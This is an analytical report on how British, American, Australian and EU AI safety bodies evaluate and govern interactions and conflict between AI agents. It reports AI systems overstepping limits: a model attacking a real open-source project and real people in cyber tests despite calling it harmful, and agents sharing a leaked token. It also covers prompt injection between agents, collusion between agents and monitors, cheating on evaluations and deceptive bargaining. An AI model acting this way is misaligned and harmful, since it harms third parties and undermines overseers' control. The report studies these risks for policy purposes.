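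Tighter network controls should prevent much of this kind of sharing. They will also make AISI less likely to learn about interaction by accident, so it will need planned tests to find out how agents treat each other.

AISI is also introducing real-time monitoring. As part of this, it plans to have a second model review each action before the agent carries it out. AISI concedes that this is difficult in cyber tests, because permitted and forbidden actions both look like attacks. The setup could also let the agent and monitor collude, a problem AISI proposes to study in its agenda.

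### Replaying an agent's decision

In October 2026 AISI and Anthropic published further analyses of the attack on the open-source project. They restarted models partway through the task and watched what the models did next, a method that could also help explain the cooperation. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays under similar conditions.

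AISI also gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out anyway, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning". It cautions that it studied only cyber tests, and that a model's written reasoning alone cannot establish what caused its actions.

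AISI could replay the discovery of the token in the same way. It could start many copies of a model at the moment one agent finds another's account, and vary whether the owner appears to be a copy of the same model, a different company's model or a declared competitor. If agents took over a competitor's account but not a copy's, that would suggest the peaceful outcome in July resulted from the agents' shared identity or task. The replays that Kumari and The Indian Express describe cover only the attack on the open-source project.

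A replay holds one side's history fixed, so it can measure an agent's first response to another agent but not a conflict that develops over many moves. Measuring that would require both agents to keep acting.

The replays also show that an agent's stated views don't reliably predict how it treats others. Mythos 5 gave sensible answers about harm and attacked anyway, so an evaluator who only asked an agent whether sabotaging a rival would be harmful could wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

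### Planned tests with more than one AI system

AISI has also run tests that set AI systems against each other, with one system trying to catch another. In December 2025 it announced an adversarial evaluation of monitoring systems that look for sabotage by AI coding agents. In July 2026 it described early lessons from attacks on the monitors that leading AI companies use internally. As in the debates and the detective game in AISI's agenda, no compromise would leave both sides better off, so these tests can't serve as conflict evaluations.

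AISI's list of posts includes no study of bargaining and no comparison between teams of agents and single agents, although the agenda proposed using teams to draw out better performance. AISI's staff may have published such experiments in papers that did not get a post.

AISI describes its study of 177,000 agent tools as a way to monitor the tasks that agents perform today. Such a study can help identify where agents acting for different principals are likely to meet, such as payment services, but it cannot show whether they bargain or retaliate when they do.

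## How does the US centre treat systems of several agents?

CAISI treats groups of agents mainly as a security problem. It wants to know how an attacker could take over an agent, and how an agent with broad access could damage the systems around it. In January 2026 it asked the public about threats to multi-agent systems. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also working on ways to identify agents and on security controls for groups of them. As far as NIST's announcements show, CAISI has not tested how agents with partly opposed objectives interact.

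The centre's focus on demonstrable national security risks is part of the reason. Conflict between agents is hard to count as such a risk while most of the evidence comes from simulations. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still set out that focus in November 2026. The page uses the centre's newest name, which followed a presidential order of 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

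### Hijacking and the request of January 2026

CAISI's earlier work on agents dealt with hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. The centre's technical staff published a post on how to test for this in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. A basic test gives one agent an ordinary task, exposes it to a planted instruction and measures how often it obeys. The planted text doesn't react to the agent, so the test can't show a dispute building up. It is still useful for studying conflict because agents could hijack each other. For example, a seller's agent might hide "accept any price" in its offer, and a buyer's agent that ignores hidden instructions is harder to cheat.

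A year later CAISI widened the subject. On 8 January 2026 it published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a formal call for public comment with a deadline of 9 March. The request sets aside the flaws that agents share with other software and concentrates on three kinds of risk that come from the AI models inside them:

- attacks on a model, either during training, by poisoning its data, or in use, by indirect prompt injection (the planted instructions described above);
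- models in which someone has deliberately placed a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off;
- models that nobody has compromised but that still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example through specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose) or by pursuing misaligned objectives.

The third category comes closest to conflict because it needs no attacker. NIST's examples, though, are of models that depart from what people wanted, which leaves out conflicts between loyal agents. The category also covers only harm to three properties of a computer system: that secrets stay secret, that data stay correct and that the system stays usable. Some hostile acts harm one of these and others harm none:

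| What an agent does to a rival | Property it harms |
|---|---|
| Reads the rival's private price limit | Confidentiality |
| Alters the rival's stored orders | Integrity |
| Floods the rival's booking service with requests | Availability |
| Threatens to do one of these things unless the rival gives way | None, unless it carries out the threat |
| Rejects every deal that would benefit both | None |

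A security test built around these properties could therefore catch sabotage but would miss a failed bargain or a successful threat. It would also miss the restaurant problem, because the booking site works correctly while the assistants fill every table.

### What CAISI asked about multi-agent systems

CAISI asked directly about multi-agent systems. Question 1(e) is about the unique security threats that affect "multi-agent systems, distinct from those affecting singular AI agent systems". Question 2(b) includes use in multi-agent systems among the factors that could change how well security measures work. Question 4(c) is about managing the risks of an agent's dealings with "counterparties", and the last of its five examples is "Interactions with other AI agent systems".

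The last of these passages matters most for conflict, because a counterparty is normally on the other side of a deal and its agent probably has a different principal. In the background to the request, by contrast, CAISI describes larger agent systems as "containing multiple sub-agents with software that orchestrates their interactions", which sounds like one company's agents working on a single job. A respondent could have answered 4(c) by describing how purchasing agents threaten or retaliate against each other, but CAISI did not ask for this, and the words "conflict", "collusion", "negotiation" and "retaliation" do not appear in the request.

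CAISI also told respondents with little time to concentrate on nine of its 24 lettered questions, and all three passages on multiple agents fall outside those nine. This looks like a sign of low priority, but a weak one. If CAISI had picked nine questions at random, it would have missed all three with probability

(15 × 14 × 13) / (24 × 23 × 22) = 0.22

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026, while the request was still open, CAISI launched a programme to help companies adopt agents with confidence. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* identifies the main worry as a fragmented market in which agents cannot work with each other or with outside systems, so people don't use them.

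The initiative has three pillars. Under the first, NIST helps industry develop voluntary standards and promotes American leadership in international standards bodies. The second supports open protocols, the shared rules that let agents from different companies exchange messages, and the National Science Foundation helps fund open-source projects. The third is research on security and identity. NIST's page for the programme, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), states that the identity research aims to enable "secure human-agent and multi-agent interactions".

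Better protocols reduce conflict by making it easier for two agents to find a bargain, but they also increase it by bringing more agents with different principals into contact. CAISI announced plans for listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) mentions finance as one of these sectors, and trading agents there routinely face others with opposed interests. However, sessions about adoption may not address conflict, because a company can adopt an agent without knowing how it behaves in a dispute.

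### What agent identity can and cannot do

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory took up identity in a concept paper on how agents identify themselves and what they may do, with comments due by 2 April 2026. Identity and authorisation systems generally work in five steps:

1. A company registers its agent and gives it a credential, typically a secret key with a certificate that ties the key to the company.
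2. When the agent contacts another system, it proves that it holds the key by signing a fresh random number. An impostor can't reuse an old signature.
3. The other system checks what the company has authorised, for example spending up to $500 on office supplies before Friday, and refuses anything else.
4. Both sides record each action together with the credential behind it.
5. If something goes wrong, the company cancels the credential.

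With these steps, a court or an insurer can work out whose agent did what. That would have been harder in AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, because several agents used one leaked token and GitHub's records alone would have shown a single account. With separate credentials, the records would have distinguished the agents, provided that none of them gave its key away too.

None of the steps stops a dispute between agents whose identities are genuine. Suppose two delivery companies share a warehouse with ten loading slots a day. Each needs about five, but the warehouse doesn't limit how many each company's agent can book. One agent takes six because a lorry is late. The other books eight the next day to protect itself, the first responds by taking all ten at midnight, and soon lorries queue outside while booked slots stand empty. Every booking is validly signed, within the agent's authority and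 accurately recorded, but both companies are worse off than if each had kept to five.

The warehouse could end the dispute by capping each agent at five slots. Authorisation can limit the damage from a conflict when someone knows a fair division in advance. But a fixed cap blocks useful trades, such as one company lending a slot on a quiet day, and nobody can set caps for every dispute between agents that meet on the open internet.

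Identity helps in another way, by letting agents remember who has harmed them. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and suppose there is a probability *d* of another round after each one. An agent faces a partner that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. The agent can expect 3/(1 − *d*) points in total from cooperating throughout. If it defects, it gets 5 points at once and 1 in each later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

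3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. If the agent could return under a new name each time, and its partner trusted strangers, it could collect 5 points in every round and would have no reason to cooperate. Reliable identity removes that option.

But knowing another agent's identity doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each agent expects the other to defect, neither gains by cooperating. Credentials would not have helped the two error-prone tit-for-tat players either, because they already knew whom they were playing.

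### Security controls for one agent and for several

NIST also plans more detailed security guidance, including a document specifically for multi-agent systems. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for five uses of AI: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, multi-agent systems and the work of AI developers. An overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53, adapted to a particular use.

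More than a year later, NIST had not published either of the two overlays for agents. On 20 October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as "proposed use cases". The only overlay document available to download there was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST prepared for a workshop in January.

The multi-agent overlay may not cover agents with different principals even when it is finished. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes the proposed uses as single and multi-agent AI "within an organization", and DHInsights, a health technology outlet, describes several agents that coordinate to complete complex workflows. NIST says the overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, the same three properties named in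 the January request. An overlay with this scope might well stop one compromised agent from infecting the others, but it would offer little guidance on a buyer's agent and a seller's agent from different companies.

The omission could matter even though the guidance is voluntary. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an analysis for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Lam (2026) expect a NIST standard to become the measure of reasonable care in negligence suits and to be used in government purchasing and insurance. If they are right, a company that follows an overlay without conflict tests will have little commercial reason to add them.

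### Who answered the request, and what they wanted

According to Wallsten and Lam, CAISI received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. Most asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. Respondents broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection was the greatest threat. Many wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, and several companies offered their own products as the model. Neither conflict nor collusion between agents is among the ten main themes that Wallsten and Lam identify.

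They also list the questions that each of 72 filings addressed. Question 1(a), on threats to agents in general, is listed by letter for 31 filings, question 1(e), on multi-agent systems, for 16, and question 4(c), on counterparties, for 10. The true numbers are probably higher, because many entries list only a group of questions by number, without letters. CAISI's advice on which questions to prioritize may explain much of the gap, since its short list included 1(a).

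Some respondents did discuss groups of agents, usually as a way for problems to spread. CRA (2026), an association of computing researchers, warns of cascading failures in multi-agent systems. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, lists "multi-agent dynamics" among possible threats. Anthropic mentions multi-agent systems as a way to coordinate parallel work.

Researchers at Princeton came closer to the causes of conflict in *RFC AI Agent Security*, which argues that unreliable behaviour is a security weakness even without an attacker and connects this to the question about multi-agent systems. Better reliability would prevent some of the mistakes that start a cycle of retaliation, but it would not remove the agents' opposing interests.

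The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, asked for more than any of these. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, argues on its behalf that the security of a group cannot be inferred from the security of its members. A body that certifies agents one at a time could therefore approve a system whose agents do harm once they interact. He gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents reportedly created a "religion" and new malware that no designer intended. The example shows that many agents can produce odd results when they interact, but Mallah does not separate what the agents did on their own from what their users prompted them to do.

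Several of his requests would bring CAISI closer to evaluating conflict between agents. He wants evaluators to test agents with "simulated adversarial agents in the environment" and to see how agents behave when different principals give them contradictory instructions. He also wants whole populations of agents to be monitored, and suggests borrowing from bank regulation, where supervisors test how a shock would affect many connected firms at once. Finally, he proposes an attestation system in which an agent would prove who controls it, which model it runs on and what it is allowed to do.

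But his list of multi-agent threats does not include conflict. It consists of unplanned coordination, hijacking that spreads from agent to agent, simultaneous failure of agents built on the same model, tacit collusion and weak authentication. In a security test, an adversarial agent's goal is usually for the other agent to fail, so an evaluator who wanted to measure conflict would have to give the adversarial agent something to gain from a settlement.

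Mallah's priorities are also more modest than his diagnosis. He calls the lack of a proven method for predicting or detecting unplanned coordination the most critical gap in research. But his first recommendation for NIST and CAISI is reliable shutdown, followed by standards for undoing an agent's actions and then identity for agents that deal with each other. CAISI could follow all three recommendations without testing a group of agents.

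Two organisations with a closer interest in conflict seem not to have taken part. Wallsten and Lam's list doesn't include the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues, or the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how conflict between AI systems could cause suffering on a very large scale. But the list is incomplete, since it also omits the Future of Life Institute and CRA, which both responded. The Cooperative AI Foundation worked on the subject elsewhere, in a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution in Paris. The workshop led to *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo on risks from interactions between agents that different organisations run. The foundation believes current governance frameworks cannot handle these risks.

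### CAISI's publications and evaluations since spring 2026

CAISI published its own account of the comments in May 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. The abstract doesn't mention multi-agent systems, but it is only five sentences long, which leaves room for little beyond the most common answers.

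The most recent publication, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), deals with people rather than groups of agents. It announced a draft guide on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. Uplift usually means how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, so the obvious experiment compares people who have the system with people who don't. Between this publication and the earlier one, NIST also announced a consortium with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI.

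None of this output clearly reflects what Mallah asked for. NIST's work on identity for multi-agent interactions and its planned multi-agent overlay each match one of his requests, but NIST announced the identity work in February 2026 and the overlay in August 2025, before he submitted his response on 7 March 2026.

CAISI's published model evaluations don't cover systems of several agents either. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. NIST presents each evaluation as an assessment of a single model. CAISI's research blog has a post on agents that cheat in evaluations, but that problem can arise with only one agent.

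These are a small part of the total. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Officials from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI may therefore have tested agents against each other in a military simulation without announcing it.

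CAISI is unusually well placed to test agents from different developers against each other. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Edwards (2026) notes in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards. With one agent from each of the five companies, CAISI could form ten pairs. The published descriptions of the agreements cover evaluations and "targeted research", but not whether CAISI may test one company's unreleased model against another's.

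Chinese models would present less of a legal obstacle. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI could place either in a negotiation with an American agent without the developers' help. Its mandate already includes assessing American and foreign systems.

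## What has Australia's institute published on agents of different organisations?

The Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication is about AI agents that interact across organisations. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it from Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and released it on 10 August 2026. The British and American institutes treat interacting agents mostly as a problem of collusion or security. The Australian publication comes closer to conflict because it covers failures that arise when agents act for parties with divergent interests. These failures include deceptive bargaining and the overuse of shared resources, but not threats, retaliation or escalating disputes.

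*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) presents an analytical framework based on published research and on conversations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. It reports no new tests of models and makes no policy recommendations. The Australian government does not guarantee that the report is accurate, reliable or complete, and publishing it does not commit the government to any course of action. The choice of subject is therefore better evidence of the institute's interests than any particular claim in the report.

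### An earlier report on agents within one organisation

Gradient Institute had already written about interacting agents with the same department's support. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, considered a single organisation that controls all the agents involved. They identified six failure modes:

- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent's errors spread to others, which reinforce them.
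- **Inter-agent communication failures:** agents misread or lose information, or get stuck in conversational loops.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models all fail on the same inputs.
- **Conformity bias:** agents agree with each other's mistakes instead of checking them independently.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** agents make wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do.
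- **Mixed motive dynamics:** each agent pursues a sensible objective, but together they produce a worse outcome than they could have.

Mixed-motive dynamics are close to what Hammond and colleagues call conflict, and they can occur inside one company. For example, a sales agent aiming for fast delivery and a warehouse agent aiming for low transport costs could keep rescheduling each other's lorries until both did badly.

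The 2025 report focuses more on unreliable models than on deceptive ones, because Reid and colleagues thought most of the risks to organisations at the time came from agents that weren't capable enough. They left business partnerships and competitive markets to future work.

They recommend testing in stages, from simulation to deployment, so that a company exposes itself to harm only gradually. They also recommend red teaming, where testers try to make the system fail. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues suggest starting in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with few agents and a limited set of actions, and expanding as trust in the controls grows. This works well inside one company, which can put all its own agents in the same sandbox, but the company can't do that with a supplier's agent.

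### Three tiers of governance

The 2026 report sorts interactions by the minimum governance that any two agents have in common. An order for supplies could take place in any of the three tiers:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It knows all the agents | A company's buying agent orders from the same company's warehouse agent |
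| Federated governance | The participants by agreement, or a platform | The shared framework | Two companies' agents negotiate in a marketplace |
| Open environments | No central authority | Verification, or none | A buyer's agent finds an unknown seller's agent on the web |

Under singular governance, the main danger for the buying agent is a misunderstanding. If it sends the warehouse agent a request in ordinary prose and leaves out the delivery address, the warehouse agent may guess the address. Reid and colleagues recommend "structured handoffs", in which agents exchange forms with fixed fields, so that the receiving agent asks about any field left empty.

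The 2026 report reclassifies mixed motives from a failure mode to a risk factor, which it introduces under federated governance. Federated governance can still include rivalry inside a company, because an "organisation" in the report can be a division or even a team. The sales and warehouse agents could therefore come under federated governance if their departments' interests diverged.

A company can also move to a different tier without noticing. For example, it may have built its buying agent to email human salespeople, but then one supplier starts using an agent to answer. Without changing anything, the company now has an agent dealing with another agent it does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn that asking agents to declare themselves does not reliably prevent this, because some won't.

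### Opposed interests under shared rules

Walmart already uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people still represent the suppliers. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other deliberately. Most of their evidence about negotiations between agents therefore comes from simulations and economic theory.

They attribute many of the failures to a "specification-execution gap", the difference between what a principal meant and how its agent interprets the instruction. For example, a supplier may promise to deal fairly, but its agent decides during a negotiation that bluffing is acceptable.

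**Deceptive bargaining strategies** take several forms. In "cheap talk", an agent misrepresents its position, perhaps by claiming that it has finished a job when it hasn't. In "last-mile betrayal", it builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. In "policy exploitation", it finds a flaw in the other agent and designs a strategy around it. The paper cites trading simulations as evidence of bad-faith bargaining. For last-mile betrayal, it cites a 1982 game theory paper, which can't show how often language models do it.

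The theory is still useful for deciding when a person should check a deal. Suppose a supplier's agent earns $100 on each $1,000 order, and there is a 98% chance of another order after each one. If it takes the money and delivers nothing, it gains $1,000 but gets no more orders. The future orders are worth

0.98 × 100 / (1 − 0.98) = $4,900

so cheating doesn't pay. Now suppose the buyer's agent places a single larger order worth *S* dollars, also with a 10% profit. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating only if

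0.1*S* + 4,900 ≥ *S*

which means that *S* can be at most about $5,400. On a $20,000 order, the supplier's agent would do better to cheat, unless a court or the marketplace could recover the money. Reid and colleagues propose that a person approve high-value or irreversible transactions, and the calculation shows why the threshold should depend on the value of the relationship as well as the buyer's budget.

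**Shared resource management failure** occurs when agents pursuing their own tasks use up something they all need. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 requests a day to an online service, and each sends requests at a rate of 200 a day. The supply runs out at noon, after each agent has made 100 requests. If one agent halves its rate, the supply lasts only 38 minutes longer, and that agent gets 53 requests while the others get 105 each. If all ten halve their rate, each still gets 100 and the supply lasts all day.

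Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint does not solve the problem and that a shared framework has to enforce limits. They cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a resource such as a fishery or pasture. Given neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. This behaviour fits the definition of conflict used for conflict evaluations.

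**Algorithmic collusion** harms consumers and usually benefits the companies whose agents collude. The agents may discuss prices openly, signal to each other covertly, or learn from each other's prices that competing hard is unprofitable. The paper's strongest evidence comes from German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. It reports that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, compared with the 28% that Hammond and colleagues give for markets with two. Those algorithms were not language models, but language models have also raised prices together in simulations.

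A related failure, **destabilising dynamics**, occurs when many agents react to the same signal at once. If one energy retailer cuts its price slightly, thousands of shopping agents could switch to it together, then all leave if it raises its price to cope with demand. Reid and colleagues class this as a failure of infrastructure and environment, because no agent needs to act against another.

They also set out who could apply each control:

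| Failure | Company that deploys an agent | Shared framework |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive bargaining | Human approval of major transactions | Standards of conduct, arbitration, reputation records, enforceable commitments |
| Shared resource failure | None listed separately | Usage limits, quotas or prices, joint simulations, automatic slowdowns |
| Algorithmic collusion | Structured messages, monitoring, tests of whether agents behave differently when unwatched | Mandatory use of the company's controls, monitoring of the whole market |
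| Destabilising dynamics | None listed | Delays before transactions, automatic pauses |

Some controls for deceptive bargaining could also prevent a bargain from failing. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $12,000 and a supplier would accept $9,000. If the buyer's agent insists on paying no more than $10,000 and the supplier's agent on receiving at least $11,000, they may walk away from a deal worth a combined $3,000 to the buyer and supplier. Reid and colleagues suggest letting agents prove certain claims, such as having sufficient funds, without revealing details such as an account balance. If agents could prove their price limits to a neutral program in the same way, the program could confirm that a deal was possible without disclosing either limit.

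### Unknown agents on the open web

In open environments, a buyer's agent may not know who controls the seller's agent, or even whether it is dealing with an agent or a person. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every counterparty as potentially adversarial, however cooperative it seems. A company can either give its agent a narrow task and few permissions, or let it work more freely and rely on voluntary standards and public infrastructure to identify trustworthy partners. Reid and colleagues call the second arrangement "polycentric governance". Most of the infrastructure it needs does not exist yet.

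They point out that agents in these conditions can no longer distinguish miscoordination from hostile behaviour. That matters for conflict because a mistake can start a cycle of retaliation, as it does between two tit-for-tat players. Suppose 5% of suppliers are hostile, and that hostile suppliers miss half their deliveries while honest ones miss 5%. The share of missed deliveries that come from honest suppliers is

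(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 66%

An agent that treated every missed delivery as an attack would be wrong about two times in three. Under the paper's advice, the agent has to limit what the supplier can do to it but does not have to retaliate. This should prevent some feuds, but also lose the agent some good deals with honest suppliers.

A seller's agent could also fake a good reputation through a Sybil attack, in which one party registers many identities and has them vouch for each other. To a buyer's agent, the seller then appears to have many satisfied customers. As evidence that agents fabricate identities, Reid and colleagues mention Moltbook, the social network for agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. This is weak evidence of deception, because one person can openly run many agents.

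Of the strategic and incentive failures, the authors describe only collusion separately for open environments, where agents can collude by using false identities or by shaping the records and norms that newcomers rely on. They discuss competition for influence under a different heading, "substrate capture". They cite an experiment in which more capable agents got significantly better results in negotiations, and say such agents might use their profits to buy more computing power and become even more capable. They suggest ceilings or redistribution as remedies, but an individual company could not impose either.

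Companies can't build the missing infrastructure alone either. Reputation systems would need to resist Sybil attacks and language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when summarising feedback. Reid and colleagues say no deployed system does both. They suggest that a standards body might organise a solution for identity with government funding, but they know of none that has done so.

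### Retaliation and escalation

The glossary of failure modes in the 2026 report has no entry for conflict, retaliation, threats or escalation. However, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a web page that summarises the report, describes strategic and incentive failures as cases where harmful strategies emerge "like conflict or collusion". The department may have been thinking of the overuse of shared resources when it mentioned conflict.

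Reid and colleagues come close to describing retaliation in two passages of the report. In one, they note that agents may take more of a shared resource when they see others taking too much, which depletes it faster. They cite a 2017 study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, which were not language models. In the other, they give an example of price collusion in which sellers' agents learn that competitors will match any price cut. The prospect of retaliation keeps prices high, which harms customers rather than the agents' principals.

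In the report's example of an unauthorised purchase, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a several-day negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The report proposes that the agent confirm its authority before closing the deal and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. Otherwise, the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process, and the report's analysis stops there.

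But suppose the supplier has already shipped the hardware. The buyer's agent withholds payment, the supplier's agent holds back the next delivery, and the buyer's agent cancels its other orders. The paper acknowledges that arbitration works only at human speed, so the agents could make many such moves before anyone read the first complaint. The transaction delays it proposes for unstable markets might help too, by giving people time to intervene.

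Reid and colleagues say they weighted their selection by current evidence, which may partly explain the omission. There is evidence of collusion from real petrol stations, whereas much of the work on escalation between language models uses simulated military crises. But they also include substrate capture, which they say no one has observed at scale, so a lack of real cases can't be the whole explanation.

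The report also excludes cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules, such as a company ordering its agent to sabotage a rival. It does not directly analyse encounters between consumers' personal agents, which leaves out much of the restaurant problem.

### Testing agents that belong to different organisations

The report's discussion of testing is more useful for understanding conflict between agents than its list of failures. Reid and colleagues argue that deceptive bargaining, tacit collusion and overuse driven by divergent interests arise only when the agents' goals differ. A company that tests its buying agent against a copy of that agent playing the supplier may therefore miss them. The real supplier's agent may run on a different model with different instructions, and the buyer can't inspect it.

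The paper proposes "multi-participant arenas", shared test environments in which agents from several principals interact over long periods and all the principals see the results. An evaluator could adapt such an arena to evaluate conflict with little change, by recording threats and failed bargains as well as collusion. The shared framework would provide the environment and require its members to take part. The paper doesn't propose that a government institute run it.

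Open environments are harder to test. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes an evaluation alongside a handful of others. Six months later it competes with dozens of agents for scarce slots, and the other agents have changed their strategies. Also, while a test can show that an agent has a capability, it can't rule out that the agent is hiding one. Reid and colleagues conclude that the less a company knows about the conditions its agent will face, the more it has to test what the agent can do instead of what it tends to do. A conflict evaluation measures tendencies, so it would be least reliable for encounters between unfamiliar agents, which have no shared rules to contain a dispute.

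### Guidance for businesses

The department published separate versions of the findings for businesses and policymakers. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) turns the findings into brief advice from the National AI Centre, a government body that helps organisations adopt AI. It recommends that companies evaluate their agents together as a system, and agree on safeguards, monitoring and points for escalation with other organisations before their agents interact. It also recommends that companies assume an unknown agent might attack their own agent, manipulate it or be incompatible with it, and limit what their own agent can access. Solomon does not discuss how an agent should respond when another breaks a deal, though she says the centre will publish more guidance on agents.

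Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* links to a later explainer on cases inside AI companies where agents meant to work alone found each other and began working together. Like AISI's tests in July 2026, these cases involve unplanned cooperation rather than conflict.

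## Do the European Union and the international network test for conflict between agents?

The European Union names conflict between AI systems in a code that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, but the code lets each company judge whether conflict is a serious enough risk to test for. Neither AISI's research agenda nor CAISI's request for comments mentions such conflict, and the Australian report leaves it out of its list of failures. The International Network has run joint tests of AI agents, with the EU taking part, but each agent worked alone.

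### Conflict in the Code of Practice

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, and companies choose whether to sign. An appendix to its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists possible sources of systemic risk, which is the AI Act's term for a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

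Ten of the listed sources are propensities, meaning a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. The last two of these are "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" and "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems". A separate list, mostly about a model's circumstances, includes "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems".

The ninth and tenth entries cover the same three failures that Hammond and colleagues identify. Calling conflict a propensity also fits the idea of a conflict evaluation. The Code treats the propensity as belonging to one model, but conflict also depends on the other agent. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can miss such problems if it tests its agent only against a copy.

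*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (2025), by Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the Code as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interactions between agents. It also says the Code clarifies companies' obligations to mitigate these risks. This second claim is too generous, because most of the obligations apply only after a company has concluded that a risk is systemic.

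### When a company would have to test

Before putting a model on the EU market, a company that has signed the chapter must assess it in roughly six steps:

1. It lists risks that could be systemic, under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Conflict with other AI systems comes in here, as one possible source.
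3. It decides which of the risks are systemic. It then adds four that every signatory must include: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.
4. For each risk that remains, it writes scenarios, gathers information, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If they aren't, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
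6. It reports the results to the AI Office.

Signatories to the Code therefore have to test for cyber offence however dangerous they think it is. They also have to consider the sources of risk, but they have to test for conflict between agents only if their own analysis in the second and third steps makes it part of a systemic risk.

The condition could be hard to meet. If AI assistants booked every table in town, the harm could spread widely, but a company could argue that the risk is not specific to the most capable models because a cheap older model can make bookings too. That argument would be weaker for agents that buy supplies for hospitals and plan months ahead. If two of these agents retaliated by cancelling each other's deliveries, their planning ability could make the dispute longer and more damaging. Hammond and colleagues expect that conflict may get worse as agents become more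 capable, which supports treating such cases as systemic.

Conflict between agents could also fall under loss of control, one of the four compulsory risks. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This might happen if two agents retaliated against each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. Their examples of how control might be lost include deception and power-seeking but not conflict, so a company could cover loss of control thoroughly without testing two agents together.

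If a company concludes that conflict between agents is a systemic risk, its evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include simulations, so a conflict evaluation would be permissible, but the standard it would have to meet is unclear. A company testing for conflict would have to choose among simulated crises, shared-resource games and other academic experiments that measure different things, whereas for cyber offence it can start from established benchmarks.

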